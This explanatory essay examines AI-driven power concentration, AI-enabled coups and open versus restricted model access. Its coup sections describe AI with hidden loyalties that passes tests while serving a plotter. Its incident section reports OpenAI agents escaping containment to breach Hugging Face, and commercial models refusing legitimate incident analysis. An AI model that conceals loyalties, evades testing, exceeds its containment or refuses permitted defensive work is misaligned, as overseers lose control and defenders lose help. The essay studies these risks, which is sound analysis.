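A single company would find it harder still. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital, such as machines and factories, at about $400 trillion. It also estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, a company that began with $1 trillion would need nearly nine years to pass the world total, compared with nine months if it doubled its capital every month. It would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout those years, without the government stepping in. Forethought later raised its estimate of how plausible this was, because AI might already have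 improved itself a great deal by that stage.

Governments could also slow a runaway leader by taxing it, but rapid growth makes capital easier to move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new money into the other. With a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade, but with a 100% return this takes no more than a year. Countries would therefore have to agree on taxes, and a country that refused could attract enough capital to outgrow those trying to punish it.

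Physical limits would eventually stop the doubling, but too late to prevent dominance, since the leader would pass half of world output in the eighth year. After 14 years, the leader would produce about 164 times as much as the whole world does today. At today's energy use per unit of output, that would require roughly 2% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and six more doublings would require more than all of it. The leader could use energy more efficiently or collect it in space, where far more is available. Practical limits come much sooner, because mines, factories and power lines take years to build, and nobody has yet doubled a large industrial economy in one year.

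### The evidence in 2026

US workers' share of income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 53.7% in the previous quarter and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

According to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), the combined income of all US workers has also fallen below half of gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces, for the first time since 1929.

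The two series cannot be compared directly with each other or with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give. The bureau's figure covers only businesses outside farming, while the broader one covers the whole economy, and such measures can also differ in what they count as workers' income.

These figures fit the argument's prediction about income, but they do not show that AI caused the fall. The bureau had already reported a long decline in labour share by 2017, years before ChatGPT was released. Weaker unions, less competition between companies and factories moving abroad could all have contributed. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026, but the national total does not separate out profits from replacing workers with AI.

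The figures also do not show the general replacement of labour that the argument depends on. US workers still receive around half of what the economy produces, whereas full automation would push their share towards zero.

The evidence that ownership is narrow is clearer, at least at one leading company. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that the seven founders each held shares worth about $20 billion the next day. Together they own roughly an eighth of the company but have 50.1% of the votes. They have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding. Employees' shares and options were worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s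 record IPO*, and the company had about 5,300 staff.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the stakes of Anthropic's largest outside owners at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, all in non-voting shares. The two companies have other kinds of influence. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them over the next decade, and 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the sales platforms of big cloud companies. Anthropic warns in its filing that these partners may put their own needs for computing power first.

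The listing lets ordinary savers buy shares, but most of the gains came earlier. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.1 trillion in November 2026, an 18-fold rise, although part of the rise was new money from investors. Savers who owned shares in Amazon or Google's parent company benefited indirectly. The new fortunes are also uncertain, since the share price fell from $97 to $85 in a day.

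### Rich but powerless, or poor and unfree

People could still be well off in a very unequal world. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without inherited capital can affect the wider world. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, where people stay wealthy but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the 14-year example, the rest of the world has almost twice its original income but only about 1% of world output.

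Kulveit and colleagues consider even this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources. People who care mainly about living standards might accept it. The disagreement is partly about values, so better forecasts alone would not resolve it.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for people struggling to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Suppose a family earns $100 and spends $30 of it on food, heating and housing. If its income doubles to $200 but those prices rise tenfold, the same necessities cost $300. That much competition for resources looks distant, however. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They also note that the price of a typical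 American house would still buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Liberty could disappear much sooner, while people were still comfortable. It depends less on how much people own than on whether they can remove a government that mistreats them, and whether its police and soldiers would obey an order to stop them. Wealth affects this when rich companies can buy political influence or when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes and service, which would also make a deliberate seizure of power easier. Two countries with the same inequality and average income could differ in whether citizens can vote out a government that cuts their payments. Omanis' gains in health were real, but no election could have removed the sultan if he had stopped paying for them.

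## The argument that a small group could take or keep power with AI

Rulers have depended on other people to take and keep power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, overthrew his father in 1970 with the help of British officers, and he needed soldiers, police and officials to stay in power for almost fifty years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this dependence, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

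### What counts as extreme power concentration

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* separates "power-to", the ability to produce an effect, from "power-over", the ability to make people do what they don't want to do. A company that cures a disease with AI gains power-to, and it also gains power-over if it can withhold the cure from a country until that country changes its laws.

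Power also comes from several sources, which the sociologist Michael Mann lists as ideological, economic, military and political. Having one kind of power often brings little of the others. A senior FBI official, for instance, may find it hard to become rich or famous. Extreme concentration would require one group to win most contests for every kind of power.

Writers on AI define "extreme" power concentration differently. 80,000 Hours defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adds that the arrangement must severely disempower a majority of people and become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) asks how likely it is that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The table applies these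 definitions to four imaginary cases.

| Case | 80,000 Hours | *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* | nonplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general seizes one medium-sized country | No | No | No |
| One person rules the world for five years, then loses power | Yes, for five years | No, because others reversed it | No |
| A party of 2,000 people rules the world permanently | Unclear | Probably | No, because the group is too large |
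| Ten people make every important decision and nobody can ever remove them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A coup in a single country does not meet any of the definitions. Even the most powerful government today does not make all the important decisions, so a group that seized it could still be far from making them all. A low estimate for very small groups would not be completely reassuring, since the other eight billion people might be no better off under the party of 2,000 than under ten rulers.

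### Why plotters have needed other people

In *Seizing Power*, a book cited in *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Few officers want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so an officer may back whichever side he expects to win, even if he prefers the other.

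Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 90% chance of joining and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems can do the work of 15 of them, the plot needs only five officers, and the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a plot can gain or lose nearly everyone within hours.

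Plotters need active help from fewer people than this may suggest. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But plotters still need the rest of the army to stay in its barracks, and they need someone to carry out the unpleasant orders. The men who tried to oust Gorbachev in August 1991 held the nuclear briefcases, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

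Rulers also need people to stay in power. Generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials can remove a leader who loses their support, and lower officials can delay an order until it no longer matters. Ordinary workers can strike. Large projects have required huge numbers of people who were at least willing to take part. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. If AI systems did all this work, a ruler would no longer need those people's consent. Institutions would also depend less on people economically, and Kulveit and colleagues consider that dependence a main reason why institutions serve people at all.

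### AI that is loyal to a leader

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors for coups. One is that the head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they obey only that person. The danger is greatest in the armed forces. A president might push for military AI to put presidential orders above the law, and the generals might agree for fear of falling behind a rival country.

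Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order from the top, such as an order to fire on a crowd, and a president who expects them to refuse may not give it. Armies want weapons that obey the chain of command, but a machine built only to obey would carry out illegal orders too. One built to obey the law would need some way to judge what the law required, perhaps within seconds and with only the president's account of the facts.

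Loyal AI could also increase a leader's power without any weapons. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and any of them could be disloyal or lazy. With AI, a much smaller staff could read messages, censor news and identify opponents. Davidson and colleagues think this could end in an executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on their own power. It would probably happen in steps, each of which might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

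This kind of loyalty is at least fairly visible. Legislators, judges and officers could ask whose orders a system follows and refuse to buy it if they disliked the answer. They would have to act early, because a leader who already had enough loyal systems could ignore them.

### AI with hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would behave well in tests and appear to serve the public while working for one person or group. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a human spy, but it could operate on a much larger scale. An intelligence agency has to recruit spies one at a time, whereas many AI workers can be copies of one model, so tampering with that model would give every copy the same loyalty.

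Officials or foreign governments might use AI to take power, but Davidson and colleagues worry most about the people in charge of AI companies, because they control how the models are made. Today, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need help from staff, and any of them might tell a journalist or a regulator. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the executive could order them to build that loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to later ones without any other human knowing. Governments and armies might eventually buy those models.

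The plan has several weak points. The loyalty would have to survive later training and escape testers who were looking for it. The systems would also have to wait for the right moment, possibly for years, without revealing the loyalty in any of a vast number of conversations. And the executive would need to be sure that the AI, which would be deceiving everyone else, was not deceiving him too. 80,000 Hours points out that doubts about whether AI can be trusted might deter plotters. Better methods for making AI reliable would reduce those doubts, but better methods for inspecting models might expose the plot.

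### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people might also be the only ones able to use the best AI. Davidson and colleagues describe how senior people in a company or government could use exclusive access to superhuman systems for weapons research, strategy, persuasion and hacking, building their power until they could stage a coup. Many of the early steps could be legal, such as making a fortune, winning government contracts or giving politicians better advice than anyone else could offer.

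A lead of a few months at the present pace would not be enough to take or keep power, so the argument depends on a much larger gap, which could open if AI sped up its own development. 80,000 Hours calls the extreme case an "overwhelming cognitive advantage". One actor would have so much skilled AI labour that it could overpower a country directly, for example by building a military force in secret. 80,000 Hours describes this idea as close to science fiction, though some people think a big enough acceleration would make it possible.

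Exclusive access would make the other two dangers worse. Outsiders trying to detect a hidden loyalty would have weaker models than the people who planted it. A president with sole access to the best military AI could also fill the armed forces with loyal systems before opponents understood what those systems could do.

Of the three risk factors, loyalty to a leader seems to require the least new science, because most buyers already want obedient AI. But armies and ministries would have to hand over a great deal of work to it. Hidden loyalties require less cooperation from governments, because the buyers would not know about them, but they are technically harder to build.

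### The 23% estimate

The most detailed recent estimate, by nonplus, is a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It appeared in November 2026 through the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that also published Davidson and colleagues' work.

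If someone thought there was an even chance that both assumptions would hold, the estimate would add 0.5 × 0.23, or about 12%, to their overall probability of this outcome. It does not cover the other half of the cases, which include AI systems taking control for themselves. Assuming that AI is reliable removes one of the main reasons for a plotter to hesitate.

Heads of government play a part in most of the 23%. The two most likely routes, according to nonplus, are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company.

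An autocrat has already dealt with opponents at home and mainly has to overcome other countries. He would first need to take the lead in AI from the American companies that now hold it. If an elected leader teamed up with a company, the leader would bring legal command of the armed forces and the company would bring the best AI.

Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus keeps this figure low because a company's own government could notice the company gaining power and stop it. By the same reasoning, an alliance between the two is very dangerous because the government would be helping the company instead of stopping it.

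All of these figures rest on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and says that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Models like this can be very sensitive to their inputs. If a route has four steps and someone gives each a 50% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. At 60% per step it is 13%, and at 70% it is 24%. Few people could justify choosing 70% over 50%, or the reverse, but the higher figure makes the result almost four times as large.

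There is little history to check the figures against. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, which suggests a low number, but none of those democracies had AI that could replace soldiers and officials. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it rests on a reason people can examine, which is that governments, unlike companies, control police and armies. Even if the estimate were cut to 5%, the risk would still be serious because the outcome might be permanent.

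### Whether institutions and rivals would resist

Most people who are powerful now would also lose from a seizure of power. Ministers, judges, generals, rival companies and foreign governments all have reasons to resist, and they start with most of the money and weapons. 80,000 Hours counts this among the best reasons to think power might stay distributed.

Democracies have some particular protections against coups. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* explains that an army has less reason to remove a leader by force if voters can do it in an election. Coups also tend to bring sanctions, cuts in aid and diplomatic isolation. Countries between democracy and autocracy, which may hold elections but rig them, are most at risk.

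AI would weaken some of these protections more than others. An army that can wait for the next election still has less reason to rebel, however good its machines are. But elections do not remove a president's reasons for wanting to stay in power, and a president about to lose an election may have more reason to act. Sanctions would also do less harm to a country that led the world in AI than to a poor one that relied on aid. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* makes the broader objection that legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can block a decision all work because someone seizing power needs many people to cooperate.

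AI could also help people resist a power grab. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. If people's AI advisers were not biased towards the plotters, these checks would help most against a slow executive coup, when there is time to object, and would do little against a sudden military coup.

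### Whether military force is hard to seize

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, draws on his time as a company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People operate most American military equipment, guard it physically and keep it off the internet. Even the drones that the military calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and crews have to launch them. The US also has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad.

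Steckler also doubts that this will change quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns made them obsolete. American nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. He accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome but thinks it unlikely that AI could overcome all of them.

Steckler argues against the idea that AI systems might overthrow governments on their own, and his argument applies less well to human plotters. A president does not have to break into a military base, because the army already takes the president's orders. The obstacle is that soldiers may refuse an illegal order. Steckler's evidence that people still operate nearly everything is therefore good news for now, because a president would still need soldiers who could refuse.

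The size of the armed forces is a weaker protection against a coup. Someone staging one has to control the capital and keep other units from intervening, which might take only a small automated force. Holding the country afterwards would be harder, and two million troops who had not agreed to the coup would be a serious problem for its leaders.

The remaining disagreement is about how soon militaries will depend on AI. Cotra expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on it eventually. Steckler's examples come mostly from peacetime bureaucracy, and war can speed up adoption. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and it built more than a million drones in 2024. But it still needed many people to fly them, so fast adoption of a new weapon need not mean that soldiers lose their influence.

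### Whether governments can restrain companies

A company that wanted to rule would depend on buildings, electricity and staff that its government could reach. It could not hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city. In June 2026, a US government order cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models, which showed how quickly a government can act against a leading AI company when it wants to.

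Governments do not always want to restrain AI companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 at which the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. President Trump also signed the commitment, which left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Governments also cannot stop what they do not know about. Days before the lunch, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the securities regulator. Görgen writes that the company had not noticed the intrusion, and the government does not seem to have been watching closely either.

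The pledge leaves the government's legal powers intact, and the government would probably respond very differently to a company that openly challenged it. The danger is greater if the company never does so and officials come to rely on the company's systems for their own security and advice. Stronger oversight would reduce that danger, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could also help officials seize power themselves.

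### Atrocity and the loss of other values

Some of the worst crimes in history happened after a few people gained unchecked power. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours argues that democracy usually prevents such crimes, because a government needs much of the population to support its general direction. People willing to seize power may also be unusually selfish or cruel, and those who start with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them.

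The Cambodian case also counts against part of the argument about AI, because the Khmer Rouge killed on an enormous scale even though they needed farm workers and soldiers. Needing other people has only partly restrained rulers, so if AI removed that need, atrocities would become easier but not certain. A Vietnamese invasion ended the killing, but a group that ruled the whole world would have no neighbour to invade it.

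Rule by a few could be a great loss even without cruelty. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Roman rulers would have kept slavery, and few would have thought it needed defending. When many people share power, some may question what others take for granted.

A rough calculation shows how much the size of the group could matter. Suppose one person in 1,000 would use great power to find out what was right and then act on it. A random group of 25 people would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one such person, while a random group of 10,000 would almost certainly include several. Plotters would not be a random group, because they would probably know one another and have similar backgrounds. They might also have AI advisers that always agreed with them. Larger groups have risks too, because their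 members may fight and one of them may want to destroy what the others value.

### Rule that outlasts its founders

Dictatorships have often changed when the dictator died. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and within a few years his successors had dropped much of his economic policy. An AI-run government could keep following its founder's wishes indefinitely, with no need for a successor who might want something different. Strikes and uprisings would also have little effect on it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adds that people might come to depend on the ruler's AI systems for basic services, so switching them off would itself be a disaster.

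Such a regime could last a very long time without being perfectly stable. If a government has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of surviving for 34 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.02%, the government would have an even chance of surviving for about 3,500 years.

Nobody knows whether AI could make a government that stable. The systems would have to apply old instructions to situations the founder never imagined, and each replacement would have to keep the same goals. Members of the ruling group, each with loyal AI systems, might also turn on one another. AI rule could plausibly last for centuries because it would remove several known causes of collapse, but it could also create new ones.

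### Abundance and secure rulers

The rulers might be generous, since it would cost them very little. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger and the rulers gave everyone else 5% of it, people would have on average five times as much as they have now. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people could live better than the richest do today. But this would depend entirely on the rulers, who could stop at any time.

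Secure rulers might also be less brutal. Autocrats censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler whom nobody could remove would not have that fear. But such a ruler could still be brutal out of spite or fanaticism. Rulers would also have more reason than ever to crush opposition in the period before they felt secure. Once they no longer had reason to fear the public, they would have no practical reason to please it.

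One hopeful reply is that good people might end up in charge. 80,000 Hours describes someone taking power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI, though it does not find this reply or the other hopeful ones especially convincing. The public would have no reliable way to check such a person's motives beforehand, and no way to remove them if those motives changed.

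## Whether restricting access trades one danger for the other

If AI made weapons of mass destruction cheap, someone would have to keep them out of most people's hands. Anyone who took power to do this would have at least one serious argument. But whoever restricted access would also have capabilities that nobody else had, so a restriction that prevents mass misuse can give its enforcer the means to dominate the people it protects.

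The danger from the gatekeeper depends on how well the restriction works. A company that keeps one model private protects the public for only a few months, because rivals soon offer the same capability. To keep a capability scarce for decades, a gatekeeper would have to stop everyone else, at home and abroad, from training or publishing an equivalent, which would take something close to a world police force. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

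### Concentration as the lesser evil

Some participants in the online debate over 80,000 Hours' analysis of power concentration think the world should accept that trade-off. The most developed version of their argument starts from offence-dominant weapons, which no affordable defence could stop. Falling training costs would put AI able to design such weapons within more people's reach every year, and a government that delayed restricting access would have to monitor more and more people. Its proponents expect the United States and China to nationalise the first laboratories that build superintelligence, then use their lead to stop anyone else from building an unrestricted system, much as the superpowers cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons.

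The proponent of restricting access thinks every other way to manage the danger would fail without it. Defenders would have to prepare for every possible weapon, while an attacker could pick one they had neglected or release two pandemics at once. Deterrence has worked among a handful of nuclear states, but among thousands of armed groups, some would be irrational and others would misjudge their enemies. Governments could control materials instead, but if the materials were cheap and common, this would require monitoring every laboratory and order, which might take as much power as restricting AI. Governments can also loosen a restriction later, but nobody can recall a published model.

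The proponent admits that everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of a few people, but expects AI to make a good life so cheap that even slightly generous rulers would provide one. The remaining task would be to give more people a say over a small number of AI systems. For example, a legislature could vote on a system's priorities, or the system could consult digital stand-ins for the voters.

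This argument is strong only if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and the gatekeeper would have to act before anyone knew whether it was. People who stood to gain a monopoly on the strongest AI would also have a motive to claim that the threat was real, and they could keep the evidence secret on the grounds that it was dangerous.

One participant in the debate accepted that some concentration, perhaps a lot, is probably necessary, but suggested spreading strategic power while building up defences. Groups with roughly equal AI might protect at least some places, though the participant conceded that this would not work if one group's AI were far ahead. Another participant doubted that rulers would be generous, since most people today do little for distant strangers in poverty even when help is cheap, and the most generous people seldom win power.

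To avoid both dangers, someone else proposed banning superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe. The objection was that AI might concentrate power dangerously before it became superintelligent, so the ban might have to start quite soon. Like Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies, a ban would need inspectors with far-reaching powers.

Part of this disagreement is about values. Suppose, using invented figures, that over a decade wide access carries a 10% chance of an attack that devastates civilisation and a 3% chance of permanent rule by a few. Restriction cuts the chance of an attack to 4% but raises the chance of permanent rule to 8%. Because it removes six percentage points of one risk and adds five of the other, it is worth having only if permanent rule would be less than 1.2 times as bad as the attack. Two people who accepted these figures could still disagree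 about restriction, because one thought survivors of an attack might rebuild and so considered permanent rule much worse, while the other cared most about the deaths an attack would cause.

### One Western project or several

A related debate is whether Western governments should merge their most advanced AI work into a single project. Researchers who argued against merging assumed that the US government could secure several projects well. A critic replied that thieves need to break into only one, and that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or turn out to be spies.

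The arithmetic supports the critic up to a point. If each project has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft across three independent projects is 27% (1 − 0.9³). To keep the combined risk at 10%, each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5%. But a merged project would be a more valuable target, and if its leaders abused it, no Western rival would have comparable AI to resist them.

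The critic also thought the harm from AI takeover or world-ending weapons might outweigh the harm from concentrated power. The researchers doubted this, but said they had not modelled the comparison and that they put the risk from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many people do.

They also disagreed about how much delayed access would harm the rest of the world. The critic said that most capabilities spread anyway, so people could wait a few more years. The researchers replied that they worried about the imbalance of power during those years, which could have lasting effects and make totalitarian rule more likely. A short wait would probably do little lasting damage at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, but it could do a great deal if AI research ran ten times as fast.

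### Whom a restriction delays

Commey asks which people a restriction delays, whereas both debates treat restriction as affecting everyone alike. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or use a comparable foreign one. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including the many maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, often cannot get round a restriction either.

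The developer in the model chooses among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the provider hosts the model and decides who may use it.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets it later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** anyone can download a model that refuses dangerous requests by default.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** anyone can download a model with few such refusals.

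Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group finds one at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. In Commey's example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would give the group the model for certain, so if the model is worth q to its users, release adds q·e^(−λt) to the capability the group could expect to have by then under restriction. With q = 1 and t = 1, release adds e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, for sophisticated adversaries and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, for defenders. Opportunists with no other way to get the capability have a λ of nearly zero, so release adds nearly 1 for them.

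| Years since release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists with no other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1 |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries in every row, because the adversaries would probably have found a substitute anyway. This is the model's best argument for openness, but it is sensitive to the assumption that both groups find the released AI equally useful. Commey's full simulation sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which brings the one-year figures closer together, at about 0.43 and 0.47 respectively.

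### How much harm opportunists can do

Whether release does more good than harm depends on what each group does with the capability it gains. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries have it. After one year, counting only these two groups, release prevents more harm than it causes, by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 units. Opportunists gain a whole unit, so release does more harm than good overall if they cause more than about a ninth as much harm with it as a sophisticated adversary would.

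A longer time horizon would not be enough to justify release, because at these rates the defenders' advantage peaks at about 0.11 after 15 months and then shrinks, while the opportunists keep everything they gained. More productive defenders would make a bigger difference. If each unit they gained prevented twice as much harm, release could be justified even if opportunists did up to about 0.61 units of harm, instead of 0.11. None of these figures accounts for the further drawback that a released model cannot be recalled.

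Opportunists may not be as cut off as the example assumes, because they can use a comparable model once any laboratory publishes one. If such releases came at a rate of 0.5 a year, an average wait of two years, the original developer's release would add only 0.61 to their access after one year. But a download is less useful to someone who cannot run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, so an opportunist would probably have to rent access from a host that could refuse.

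Commey also ran the full model, which includes the other benefits of access and the downside of irreversible release, with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest quarter.

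Safeguards do well in these results even though sophisticated users can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13% less effective. The deterrent would weaken if someone published a copy with the refusals removed, since opportunists could download it just as easily.

A defender-first window helps only if defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take about five months on average, as in the baseline, the chance of this is 70% with a one-year window and 55% with a five-month window. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance is 11%, and even an endless window would not improve it. The baseline may overestimate how quickly defenders make repairs. At the baseline rate, they would have a roughly 77% chance of finishing within seven months, but seven months after Anthropic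 announced Mythos Preview, outside maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the reviewed flaws it had reported. The comparison is rough because some of those reports arrived late in the period.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured the rates or the amounts of harm, and Commey calls the chosen values illustrative. The percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions, not probabilities. Controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range.

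The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, which excludes the case where a single foreign release supplies them all at once. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although an AI model might be good at finding flaws and poor at carrying out an attack. Commey wants developers to record how long defenders take to deploy protection and how often providers block legitimate security work, because without these records nobody can tell whether early access gave defenders a real head start or was a privilege that protected no one.

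The model's most important gap for this dilemma is its treatment of the gatekeeper. A provider could spy on its users, censor them or cut them off, and a government could take control of the provider. Commey combines such dangers with other failures of a controlled system into one cost, and sets its one-time part at zero in the baseline. When that cost varies, the share of cases in which controlled access wins falls from 25.8% in the lowest quarter of the range to 12.7% in the highest quarter. A reader who fears permanent rule by a few would probably choose a cost far above that range, and the model provides no way to determine the right figure.

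The company deciding whether to restrict access also has its own interests. Restriction protects its subscription revenue even when it gives defenders no useful time, so the company may restrict more than is good for society. Open release can be profitable too, for example by undercutting a competitor's product, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a July 2026 case, a restriction hindered a defender. On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the platform's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

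The company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried leading commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face blamed safeguards that mistook the evidence for an attempt to attack someone. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, so it also did not have to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider.

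The attacker was software from another AI company, OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved and later contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident, as Fortune (2026) reports. The models had been in internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. After investigating, OpenAI said in August that an unreleased research model was the main cause. Keeping the model private did not protect outsiders, because OpenAI failed to contain it.

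Some coverage went beyond the evidence. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) suggests a fight between two AI systems, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model from Zhipu (another name for Z.ai) with containing the attack. GLM-5.2's only documented use was to help people reconstruct the attack from records. Nobody repeated the analysis with other models to see how much GLM-5.2 had contributed.

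The refusals seem credible, but they rest on Hugging Face's own account. The company did not name the providers or say how long an exemption would have taken, and its business depends on people sharing open models. Still, it made the moderate recommendation that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model of their own ready for work that hosted models refuse. Commey suggests that providers could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode, with logs that nobody can secretly alter. That would do more for a hospital or power company that already works with the provider than for an unknown volunteer who maintains a piece of software.

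### Cyber tools, biological weapons and persuasion

The trade-off looks different for each of the three capabilities.

| | Cyber tools | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the capability for defence | Anyone who maintains software | Mostly specialist scientists | Rival campaigns, journalists and ordinary users |
| What else an attacker needs | A target and a way to avoid getting caught | Skill, materials and a laboratory | An audience |
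| Whether society can recover from misuse | Usually | Perhaps not from the worst cases | Yes, while people can still organise |
| What a gatekeeper could do with sole access | Break into rivals' systems | Threaten others, at some risk to itself | Influence the people who rely on it |

Restricting access harms defenders most in cybersecurity, because millions of them need roughly the same skills as the attackers. Cheap tools help both sides. Commey cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute that a long simulated attack on a network cost $85 in model use with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though these models did not perform equally well. Defenders can get some of the benefit without access to the model itself. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to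 the organisations that need to fix them. The announcement included no figures on whether repairs had become faster.

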